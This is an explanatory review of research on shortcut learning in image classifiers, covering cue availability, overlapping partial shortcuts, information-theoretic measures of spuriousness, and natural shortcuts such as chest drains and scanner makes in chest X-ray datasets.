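The experiments combine the two hidden numbers into an input of 100 values. They multiply each number by a chosen strength, place it along its own random direction, and add the two results. Changing a number's strength does not change how predictive it is. The default network has eight layers and trains on 3,200 examples with squared loss.

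When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough relative to the core feature, networks relied on it more even though it predicted less well. The pattern also appeared at noise correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks with linear units, which stayed fairly close to the optimum.

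Networks were also biased towards the easier cue when both cues had the same strength but the core feature had passed through more layers of random nonlinear transformations. In an image version, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, including in cases where that colour was the less reliable cue. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does, so its size alone may help make it a shortcut.

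Linear networks show only a small bias here because the cues contain different noise, whereas in the earlier model with two weights the stronger cue supplied most of the margin. The cues in that model always agreed, so many combinations of weights classified the data equally well, and the cues' strengths determined which one training reached. When the noise differs, only one combination minimises squared loss, and doubling a cue's strength halves its best weight and leaves the predictions unchanged. If training stopped early, a linear network could still favour the stronger cue, because it learns that cue faster.

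### What the kernel theorem proves

The paper also tries to derive the difference between linear and ReLU networks mathematically. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how training on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost fixed during training, which makes the final predictions easier to calculate.

The analysis covers two-layer networks. It also assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to the class average, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It then measures how much the network's prediction function changes when one cue becomes slightly stronger. The function is equally sensitive to both cues in a linear network, but in a ReLU network it is more sensitive to the cue with the larger aμ, where a is the cue's strength.

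In a ReLU network, the stronger of two equally predictive cues ranks first. A less predictive cue can also rank first if it is strong enough. To outrank a cue that is 90% predictive, one that is 80% predictive needs to be about 1.5 times as strong, and one that is 60% predictive about 5.1 times as strong.

These results are weaker than they sound. In the linear case, making a cue stronger only multiplies the whole prediction function by a constant, which the measure ignores. Both sensitivities are therefore zero, but this doesn't show that the network uses the cues in the right proportions.

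For ReLU, the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. If the cues are equal at first and one then doubles in strength, the similarity between the old and new prediction functions falls from 1 to about 0.9999998, according to the paper's formulas. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but it can't account for the large biases in the experiments, which are much better evidence than the theorem that availability matters.

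### Birds and faces

Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on photographs. They selected 1,200 training images from a version of Waterbirds so that the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy rose on new images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to how predictive the background was.

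A test on CelebA gave a similar result. The networks had to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and smiling, the secondary cue, influenced them more than its predictiveness justified. Attractiveness was the core feature only in the sense that it was the label to predict.

The optimum reflects only how well each attribute predicts the label, not how hard it is to recognise in a photograph. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and a network trained on 1,200 images can recognise the type of bird only 85% of the time. The log-odds are then 2.9 for the background and 1.7 for the network's classification of the bird. If their errors are independent, the network does best by following the background when the two conflict. Some of the measured excess may therefore come from a shortage of data and shrink with more photographs.

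Predictiveness can't explain the networks' reliance on the background, so the researchers infer that the background is more available. That inference alone would be circular, so they also changed the images directly. Networks classified the bird more accurately on conflicting images after training with larger birds, or with backgrounds that were greyscale or had patches removed. Adding noise to the background or filtering out its fine detail also increased reliance on the bird. The effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained. These results are convincing evidence that availability affects reliance on real image content.

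Even so, the correlations were planted. The CelebA faces are ordinary photographs, but the researchers selected them so that smiling would match the label at a set rate. The tests show how networks respond to natural-looking cues at those rates, but not which rates occur in unselected data.

### Can availability be measured separately?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption that examples lie close to their class average. They split the neural tangent kernel into eigenfunctions, output patterns that a network learns at different speeds. A linear network trained on clustered data is fastest at learning the patterns that match large clusters. A shortcut that agrees with most labels creates large clusters, such as cows on grass.

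Large clusters can also have more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles and each is at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster's influence under squared loss is

π / (V + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. The table compares a cluster holding 47.5% of the data, like the cows on grass, with one holding 2.5%, like the cows on sand.

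| Variance within clusters | Influence of the large cluster | Influence of the small cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 13 |

Cluster size makes no difference when there is no variance within clusters, so the small-spread assumption removes this effect. Lim and colleagues consider the assumption risky because real images vary a lot within each cluster. They also prove that penalising large outputs leaves the ratio unchanged under squared loss, so maximising margins can't be the only source of shortcuts.

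This is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because that finding concerns reliance on a shortcut beyond the optimum, while the formula describes total reliance. The formula gives the best linear fit to the data, so the influence it assigns to large clusters is optimal for a linear model.

The paper also proposes a metric for availability in existing datasets, which is high when a set of labels matches the patterns that a network's kernel learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. This is less surprising given that the team chose the shortcut labels by looking at the networks' test predictions. On Waterbirds, for instance, the team labeled an image "waterbird" only if it showed a waterbird on water.

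In a dataset of digits with a small patch in the corner, the shortcut's measured availability rose with the size of the patch, as it should. But it also rose when the shortcut agreed with the true label more often. A simple linear example shows why this can happen even if the shortcut itself gets no easier to extract. Suppose each input has one coordinate for the animal and an equally strong one for the background. Applying the metric to the background labels gives:

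| Agreement rate p | Measured availability of the background |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The background coordinate is the same in every row. Its score rises because the background labels also increasingly match the animal coordinate. The metric therefore depends on both how easy the shortcut is to extract and how redundant it is with the core feature.

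The availability score can also miss a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. Its test predictions matched the background better than the bird, but the background had the lower availability score. The network had first learned to predict "landbird" for every image, which was correct for 78% of them, and the true labels matched that prediction better than the background labels did.

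Pretraining and architecture can both change which cue is easier to learn. When Lim and colleagues made fur colour a shortcut for telling dogs from cats, a network trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) found that a network can rely on a nonlinear cue even when a linear one is available, if the linear cue lies along an input direction that the architecture is poorly suited to learning.

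A cue's predictiveness and availability are therefore harder to measure separately in an existing dataset than to set separately in an experiment. One option is to train a network to recognise the cue on data where the cue is independent of the core feature, much as the compression study did by shuffling everything else. For a natural shortcut, this requires enough counterexamples or realistic edited images, and either may be hard to get.

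## What happens when several partial cues overlap?

A photograph of a cow usually contains several cues besides the cow, such as grass, a fence or bright sunlight, and each appears with the label some of the time. Theory often leaves out this complication. For example, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that a dataset may contain several shortcuts, but they analyse one shortcut and one core feature.

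"Redundancy" has two meanings here. Grass and a fence are redundant if they carry the same information about the label, so a network that uses one gains nothing from the other. People also call the grass redundant because it fills thousands of pixels and any patch is enough to detect it. This repetition makes the cue more available but adds no information about the label.

### Three cues at 80%

Suppose the thousand photographs contain three shortcuts (grass, a fence and sunlight), and each indicates the right label 80% of the time. A majority vote is right when at least two of the three are right. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If all three are wrong on the same 200 photographs, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than the grass alone.

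The gradient shows why a network would learn all three cues when their errors are independent but need only one when their errors coincide. Suppose the network has learned the grass and gives 80% probability to the class that the grass indicates. The 800 photographs on which the grass is right each pull on the weights with strength 0.2, and the other 200 each pull with strength 0.8, so each group's total pull is 160. Photographs on which the fence is right pull the fence's weight one way, and the rest pull it the other way. If the fence is wrong exactly where the grass is, the two totals cancel and training does not push the network to learn the fence. If the errors are independent, the fence is right on 80% of each group, which leaves a net pull of 0.6 × 320 = 192, compared with 300 at the start of training.

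Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that, in a linear model with unlimited data, each cue's contribution to the output settles at its own log-odds when the cues' errors are independent given the label, whatever other cues are present. If three cues make identical errors, their contributions sum to the log-odds of a single cue. The data don't determine how that total is divided among the three, so the split depends on the cues' availability and the network's starting weights.

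Independent errors are worse for learning to recognize the animal. The table assumes the network has learned to make the best use of the three shortcuts but has not yet learned to recognize the animal.

| Where the three shortcuts are wrong | Accuracy of a majority vote | Photographs on which all three are wrong | Pull left for learning the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same photographs | 80% | 200 | 64% |
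| Independently | 89.6% | 8 | 34% |
| Never two on the same photograph | 100% | 0 | shrinks to nothing |

Each cue has an agreement rate of 80% in every row, so measuring the cues separately would not show how well they work together. When the shortcuts fail together, no combination of them can explain 200 of the photographs, so a model still has reason to learn the core feature. When they fail independently, they combine into a better shortcut than any one of them, and only eight photographs contradict all three, few enough for a model to memorise. In the last row, the three shortcuts combine into a perfect one.

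### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, a framework from information theory, splits the information that two cues carry about a label into four parts: information unique to the first cue, information unique to the second, redundant information that both carry, and synergistic information that appears only when the cues are combined. If the label is the XOR of two random bits, the information is purely synergistic, since neither bit alone helps predict the label.

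*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates unique, redundant and synergistic information with a target made of three random bits. Cue A contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit XORed with a coin toss. Cue B contains the second bit and the result of the coin toss. The first bit is unique to A, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it takes both the scrambled version in A and the coin toss in B.

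Researchers don't agree on how to define the parts. Halder and colleagues use a definition that considers every way the two cues could occur together without changing how each relates to the label. The unique information in A is the least that A could add to B in any of these arrangements. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* describes a rival, Hi-Fi, in which redundancy and synergy can't both be above zero. Applied to two 80% cues, the definitions give these amounts, in bits:

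| | Independent errors, Halder and colleagues | Independent errors, Hi-Fi | Identical errors, both definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unique to each cue | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Halder and colleagues' definition gives no unique information to either cue even when the errors are independent, because two 80% cues could have had identical errors. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) counts the same 0.18 bits as unique. The definitions agree on the difference between redundancy and synergy, which *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) identifies with an older measure called co-information. They also agree on the sum of a cue's unique information and the synergy, which is how much that cue adds once the other is known. This sum matters most for learning, and it is 0.18 bits when the errors are independent and zero when they are identical.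 The gradient on the fence's weight is likewise positive in the first case and zero in the second.

Halder and colleagues propose measuring how spurious a dataset is by the unique information in the background. To estimate it on Waterbirds, they separate the bird from the background, use a neural network to sort each into a small number of clusters, and count how often the clusters occur with each label. Balancing the dataset reduced the background's unique information from 0.167 bits to 0.0001. The worst-group accuracy of a network trained on the data rose from 29.75% to 86.60%.

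The direction is right, but the estimate can't be a property of the dataset alone. The bird determines the label, so by the paper's first theorem the background should have no unique information even before balancing. It appears to have some unique information because the bird clusters carried less than 0.006 bits about the label. In a stacked digit-and-vehicle dataset, the digit has no relation to the label after balancing, yet its estimated unique information was still 0.25 bits. The values also aren't comparable across datasets. An unbalanced version of the stacked images scored 0.173 bits, about the same as unbalanced Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy on it was 90.73%. The measure seems to reflect what a simple encoder can extract, so it mixes redundancy with availability.

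### Which cue stands in for the others

When several cues are fully redundant, the data can't determine which one a network uses. To see which cues networks would use, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021) trained them on images in which every cue predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images with all combinations of the cues and scored the answers against each cue in turn.

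On simple drawings that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, the networks strongly preferred colour. A fully connected network and a Vision Transformer used it so exclusively that their accuracy on every other cue was at chance, while a ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less exclusively. The order was the same for all three architectures and varied little over ten random starts. The researchers attribute this order to how short a description each cue needs, and their complexity estimates correlated well with the networks' preferences. Experiments with shape, colour and texture in Trifeature also found a consistent order.

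When the researchers left the favoured cue out of the set that predicted the label, the networks switched to another easy cue, which was scale in the drawings and gender in the faces. Removing a shortcut that has redundant substitutes may therefore not help a network learn the core feature, because the network can use the next most available shortcut instead. Adding more of the harder cues did not help either in the slab data of Shah and colleagues.

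In the face experiment, none of the three labelled cues, even if used consistently, could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test images. Scimeca and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Such a cue would be even harder to rule out in a natural dataset than in this one, which was built for studying cue choice.

### Cues that narrow down the answer

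Some cues are completely reliable but only narrow down the label. In a dataset with many animals, water might exclude camels and goats without distinguishing a duck from a swan. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, built such a case by combining handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit 1 always came with a car or a cat, and the digit 2 with a dog or a truck. The label was the object in the photograph, so the digit halved the options and only the photograph distinguished the remaining two.

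The trained network behaved like a decision tree, using the photograph only to choose between the two options that the digit left open. On test images with every combination of digit and photograph, it answered "car" or "cat" for 99.73% of the images with a 1. When the image showed a dog with a 1, it answered "cat" 99.00% of the time. In a three-level version, a network narrowed the options with a patch, then a digit, then the photograph.

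An easy core feature did not prevent shortcut learning. Du inverted the colours of the digits 0–4 in the training set and left 5–9 unchanged. Although the digits are easy to tell apart, the network sorted test digits by background first and confused many 4s with 9s and 3s with 5s. This hierarchy, with background first, was much clearer than the one found with four kinds of image corruption in CIFAR-10. Du cautions that such extreme hierarchies may be hard to observe in practice.

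To test whether the network had learned more about the photographs than it used, Du froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on data in which the digit no longer restricted the label.

| Network | Correct class | Vehicle or animal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

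The 49% is close to what the decision tree predicts, because half the test images carry a digit that excludes the right answer. Retraining the last layer recovered about half the lost accuracy, so the rest of the core feature was probably missing from the network's final representation.

The digit narrowed each image to a car or a cat, or to a dog or a truck, so the network needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. It learned this distinction almost as well as a network without shortcuts, which explains the high scores in the last column more simply than Du's view that the network retained a more abstract understanding of the objects. The network had little need to learn the difference between a cat and a dog, because the digit already separated them. After retraining, it chose correctly between the two animals or the two vehicles only about 70% of the time when it had the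 broader category right.

An easy partial cue can suppress the information it duplicates in a core feature and leave the rest intact. In a natural dataset with a thousand classes, the rest could be a large part of the core feature, because a background may suggest "bird" but rarely one species.

### One cue copied many times

Copies of one cue can also crowd out a harder cue, even though the copies add no information. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies inside a network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5, where colour was an easier but less predictive cue than shape. Of the 32 units in the network's last hidden layer, 26 closely tracked colour and only four tracked shape. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 59.1% on digits with random colours.

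Their explanation uses the max-margin classifier. When two features are equally informative and one of them appears d times, the classifier gives every input a weight of 2/(d + 1), so the repeated feature has d times the total influence of the other. With nine copies, it supplies 90% of the output. In the earlier model with two weights, nine copies would have the same effect as making a cue three times as strong. Copies add influence only while many sets of weights fit the data. If the examples determine how much each feature should count, as in a linear model with unlimited data, the copies share that amount.

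The team also trained networks on ten classes of stacked images, in which both the digit and the photograph indicated the label. Accuracy was 99.84% with both present and 51.92% when an average digit replaced the real one. Refitting the last layer to use the photograph alone raised the 51.92% to about 65%, and a network trained on photographs without informative digits reached about 88.5%. The last layer's weighting therefore explains about a third of the gap between 51.92% and 88.5%, and most of the gap came from features that the network had learned poorly or not at all.

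Even 52% is well above the 10% expected by chance, whereas in the original two-class version, scrambling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The architecture may explain some of this difference. Addepalli and colleagues processed the digit and the photograph in separate networks with 512 output units each, so none of the photograph's units could be used to encode the digit.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

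Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study two partial shortcuts together. Each image shows an urban or a country car, a background such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of training images, and their mismatches are independent, so both mismatch the label in only 0.25% of the images.

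Several methods reduce reliance on a shortcut by using labels that record its value in each training image. Li and colleagues gave four such methods labels for only one of two shortcuts. When the other shortcut was misleading, the resulting models lost 1.2 to 3.9 times as much accuracy as models trained in the ordinary way. The table shows ordinary training and two of the more striking results.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
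|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| A method called DI, with background labels | 97% | 68% | 70% |
| Subsampling, with object labels | 33% | 96% | 31% |

They describe this as mitigating one shortcut and amplifying another. But accuracy can fall in this way even if the network relies on the remaining shortcut no more than before. In Alavi's linear model, the margin is the log-odds of the core feature, plus those of each shortcut that agrees with the label, minus those of each shortcut that disagrees. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.2, and two shortcuts are each right 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.4 each. When one shortcut agrees and the other disagrees, they cancel and the margin is 2.2. If training then makes the network ignore the shortcut that agrees, without changing its reliance on the other, the margin falls to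 0.8. When both shortcuts disagree, ignoring the same one raises the margin from −0.6 to 0.8.

The DI result fits this pattern well. A network that ignores the background should do equally well whether or not the background misleads, and the DI network scores 68% and 70%. The subsampling result looks more like real amplification. The two relevant groups again score close together, at 33% and 31%, but near the bottom of the original range. Balancing the object by subsampling discards about 90% of the images, so the network probably learned less about the cars and relied more on the background.

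Even so, all four methods became more accurate when both shortcuts mislead, with either set of labels. Alavi proves that in the linear model, removing another shortcut never makes the worst group worse. Removing only some of the shortcuts can be enough, because the core feature determines the prediction in every group once its log-odds exceed the combined log-odds of the shortcuts that remain. If three independent shortcuts remained, each right 80% of the time, the core feature would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time. If the three always failed together, just over 80% would be enough.

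Alavi found the same trade-off with real birds pasted onto photographs, where the background predicted the correct label 95% of the time and a watermark did so 90% of the time. Training on images with random backgrounds reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

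The evidence for ImageNet's natural shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues added a watermark to test images of cartons, which raised accuracy on that class by 30 percentage points for a standard network and 36 points for one trained with altered textures. The class has only 50 test images, so the difference between the two gains is three images. Changes in reliance on the background were also small, mostly a fraction of a percentage point. UrbanCars shows the effect much more clearly, but its two shortcuts are strong and independent by design.

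Networks also learn overlapping shortcuts at different times. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This timing affected Just Train Twice, which treats mistakes from its first stage of training as counterexamples. The method reduced reliance on the background when the first stage lasted one pass, and on the object when it lasted two. In each case, the other shortcut harmed performance more than it did under ordinary training.

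Combining a strong shortcut with a weak one doesn't always increase the harm. *MiMu* (2025) reports that performance with both shortcuts was between the results for each alone, possibly because the model relied less on the strong one. The paper leaves studying this interaction to future work.

### How overlap hides a shortcut

With more shortcuts, a network can learn to classify without using the core feature at all. Alavi trained a network from scratch on 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Combining four independent cues that are each 95% accurate can give up to 99.3% accuracy, so the network could have achieved its score without learning anything about cats or dogs.

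The gradient helps explain this. With one 95% shortcut, the gradient for the core feature is 19% of its normal size, but with four independent ones it is about 1.5%. An image on which all four mislead should occur about six times in a million, so the training set probably contained none. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with about 71% when the whole network was trained on images with all four shortcuts randomised. Retraining the last layer reached 95.7% in the bird experiment, which used a network already trained on ImageNet. That network had usable features for recognising birds, while the one trained from scratch had never developed them for cats and dogs.

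Alavi then planted eight shortcuts and tested whether changing any one of them would change the network's answers. In three of five runs, this test found no shortcuts because the other seven outweighed the changed one. Measuring the change in the network's margin instead revealed all eight. The shuffling test has the same weakness, since a negative result when cues overlap may only mean that the other cues compensated for the shuffled one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) raises a related problem with evaluating remedies: a model that avoids known shortcuts may have switched to one nobody has identified instead of using the core feature.

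## How strong and how common are shortcuts in data that nobody planted?

PadChest is a public collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count its images from each of two makes of scanner. In their training set, 88% of the images labelled with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) came from a Philips machine (219 of 248), but only 0.6% of the Philips images have that label (219 of 34,439). A paper could report either figure as the strength of the correlation.

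### What a percentage leaves out

The 88% is the chance of the cue given the label, and the 0.6% is the chance of the label given the cue. For the planted background in the thousand photographs, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of grass images show cows, so the two chances are equal. For the watermark, the first chance is 7% and the second is 90%. A benchmark's 95% may therefore not measure the same thing as a percentage from natural data.

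Skewed data can also inflate both figures. If 95% of the photographs showed cows, a meaningless mark would occur with a cow 95% of the time. Similarly, 95% of cows would stand on grass if 95% of all the photographs had grass, even if grass were just as common in the camel photographs. Kuang and colleagues make this objection, and they also reject a measure based on entropy, which captures how uncertain the label is once the cue is known. If 90% of all images show cows but 90% of the marked ones show camels, the label is equally uncertain in both sets, although the mark reverses the odds.

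An odds ratio avoids some of these problems. It divides the odds of the label when the cue is present by the odds when the cue is absent. Swapping the cue and the label doesn't change it, and neither does rebalancing the classes. It is 361 for the planted grass, 9.6 for the watermark and 7.6 for the Philips scanner. But it doesn't reflect how many examples contain the cue.

### Magnitude and prevalence

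Kuang and colleagues use two numbers. Bias magnitude belongs to a single value of a cue, such as "grass", and measures how far that value shifts the distribution of labels. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

magnitude of a = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/P(y | a)),

where the sum runs over the labels y. Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

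For grass, the label distribution shifts from 50/50 to 95/5. With natural logarithms, the magnitude is 0.5 log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. Sand has the same magnitude, so at a threshold of 0.1 every photograph has a biased value and the prevalence is 1. The watermark has a magnitude of about 0.51. Its absence has a magnitude of only 0.0006, because the 960 unmarked images are almost evenly split between the labels. Only the watermarked images exceed the threshold, so the prevalence is 0.04.

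With two balanced classes, a cue whose value indicates the right label with probability q has magnitude −½ log(4q(1 − q)). When the shortcut is present in every example, 4q(1 − q) is the share of the gradient left for the core feature, so the magnitude measures the expected slowdown. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a cue that is right about 71% of the time.

The magnitude is infinite whenever a cue value never occurs with one of the labels. This can easily happen by chance when a cue is rare, such as a mark that appears on only two images, both of cows. It can also happen by design, as in the one-to-one version of *Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated dog pictures (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023). Each of four breeds appears on its own background in 87% or 97% of its images, and on a background shared by all breeds in the rest. Each breed's own background has infinite magnitude, but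 the prevalence is below 1 because the shared background carries no information about the breed.

### Eight per cent of COCO

Kuang and colleagues applied these measures to natural datasets. They looked at gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of images from the internet, and at race and risk level in COMPAS, the output of a commercial program that rates how likely convicted people are to reoffend. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks. Magnitudes were also generally lower in the natural data.

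They argue that this difference should be common, because a cue is highly prevalent only in unusual data. If a cue is present in a share s of the images and raises the probability of its label by some amount, its absence raises the probability of the other label by s/(1 − s) times that amount. The watermark is in 4% of the images and raises the probability of "cow" by 40 points, so its absence raises the probability of "camel" by 40 × 0.04/0.96, or 1.7 points. A cue's presence and absence can both nearly determine the label only if the cue is about as common as the label it indicates.

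This result is weaker for moderate cues. The paper states that the two frequencies must match, but the proof shows this only in the limit of a perfect cue. With balanced classes, the paper's bounds allow a cue to appear in 30% to 70% of images if each value only has to reach a magnitude of about 0.1.

They also show that even matched frequencies are not enough when one label is rare. In the table, the relationship between grass and cows stays at 90% of its maximum strength while both become rarer.

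| Share of images with cows, and with grass | Cows among grass images | Magnitude of grass | Magnitude of sand | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 91% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1% | 90% | 2.23 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

In the last row, sand counts as unbiased even though 99.9% of sand images show camels, because 99% of all the images do.

The argument is most convincing for cues that are either present or absent, like a skateboard. A background can take many values, and several of them could each predict a different label.

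The empirical evidence is also limited. The paper's appendix adds two tables of personal data that also lack the benchmark pattern, one on race and income and the other on age and credit. But CelebA, another natural dataset, matches the benchmarks when the label is heavy makeup and the cue is gender. Several of these datasets come from fairness research, where the annotated attributes are race, sex and age, so they provide little evidence about how often backgrounds or watermarks correlate with labels in ordinary image collections.

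Measuring one attribute at a time also understates how many examples contain some shortcut. If a dataset had 30 independent cues, each present in 8% of images, about 92% of the images would have at least one. Each labelled cue would still have a measured prevalence of 8%, and unlabelled cues would not be measured at all.

### Debiasing when most examples are neutral

Learning from Failure (LfF), like Just Train Twice, needs no labels for the shortcut. It trains two networks together. The first is meant to pick up the shortcut, and the second gives extra weight to the images on which the first has a high loss. This works if the first network mostly fails on counterexamples.

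Kuang and colleagues point out that this method fails when most images carry no biased cue. The biased network has to learn the core feature to classify those images. Because it gets them right, the method gives them little weight, even though they are the best examples for learning the core feature. The proposed fix is to cut the biased network's training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the object's shape and leaves the network little to learn except the shortcut.

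One experiment used handwritten digits with ten background colours. In one version, every colour appeared with its own digit 98% of the time, while in another, only one colour was tied to a digit in this way.

| Training | No planted bias, average accuracy | One predictive colour, accuracy on conflicting images | Ten predictive colours, accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 85.2% | 48.5% |
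| LfF | 70.2% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| LfF with shuffled patches | 93.2% | 90.5% | 66.9% |

LfF helps in the benchmark-like version on the right but makes results much worse elsewhere. Using LfF without knowing whether a dataset is biased would be a large risk.

The top row shows that ordinary training did far better on conflicting images with one predictive colour than with ten, because the other nine colours gave the network plenty of images from which to learn the digits. It did so with fewer counterexamples. If the ten colours are equally common, counterexamples make up only 0.2% of the data with one predictive colour, compared with 2% with ten.

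The 85.2% leaves out one difficult case, in which the digit tied to the predictive colour appears on another background. Only about 2% of that digit's images are like this, and Kuang and colleagues count them as neutral. They make up about a tenth of the neutral images in a balanced test set, so a network could do badly on them without much effect on the neutral average.

The names of the test conditions also don't fit the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS. In one condition that the paper calls low in magnitude and prevalence, each of the ten colours goes with its digit half the time. Every colour then has a magnitude of 0.37, which is above the threshold, so the prevalence is 1. In the version with one predictive colour, the other nine are also above the threshold, at about 0.29, because each almost rules out one digit. A threshold of 0.5 would fit the names better.

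On datasets with natural correlations, Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0% on a language-inference dataset, but raised it from 50.9% to 59.5% on online comments and from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA. Destroying the core feature for the biased model improved all three results. So the claim that existing methods can't handle real-world biases holds better for the planted low-prevalence data than for the natural datasets.

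### Drains and scanners

Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already diagnosed the condition. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a model relied on this shortcut when a radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, and 80% did.

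That is the chance of the cue given the label. The chance of the label given the cue is much harder to get, because it requires drain labels for the far more numerous images without a pneumothorax. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes how two of its authors, neither medically trained, labelled drains in 3,709 images from the same NIH collection, all of them pneumothorax cases.

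Pedersen and colleagues filled the gap with a detector that an earlier team had trained on those labels. Their test set has these counts:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,692 | 10,494 |
| No drain | 973 | 12,437 |

By these counts, 63% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, but so do 46% of the other images. The presence of a drain raises the chance of pneumothorax only from 10% to 14%, and the shortcut's magnitude is 0.005. Drains are one of the best-known natural shortcuts in medical imaging, but their prevalence would be zero at a threshold of 0.1.

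The 46% figure is doubtful, however, because the detector learned only from images of pneumothorax and may mistake other tubes for drains. It also misses some drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that the detector had labelled as having none. If the true figure were 5%, a drain would raise the chance of pneumothorax to 60%, its magnitude would be 0.53 and the prevalence would be 0.11. The measured strength of this shortcut therefore depends almost entirely on this figure, which nobody has measured reliably.

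Later experiments often replace the natural rate of drains with a chosen one, so the correlation is partly planted even though the drains are real. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) uses test sets in which none, half or all of the pneumothorax cases have drains and none of the other images do. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) selects training images so that 75% of pneumothorax cases and 25% of the others have a drain. That gives an odds ratio of 9, compared with 2.1 in the table.

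Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also mention pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, citing an experiment in which adding such marks could reverse a network's diagnosis. Such an experiment can show that a network responds to a cue, but not how often the cue accompanies each diagnosis in the training data.

The scanner counts from PadChest are more trustworthy because they come from recorded metadata. They show that a cue's strength depends on the label. Philips machines accounted for 88% of pneumothorax cases but only 51% of enlarged-heart cases, which is about their share of all images.

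The magnitude of even the link with pneumothorax is negligible, though, at 0.0007 for Philips. This is partly because the measure understates links with rare labels. A cue that raised the probability of pneumothorax tenfold, from 0.36% to 3.6%, would have a magnitude of only 0.02. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would miss that cue, even though it could matter a great deal to a model with only 248 positive examples.

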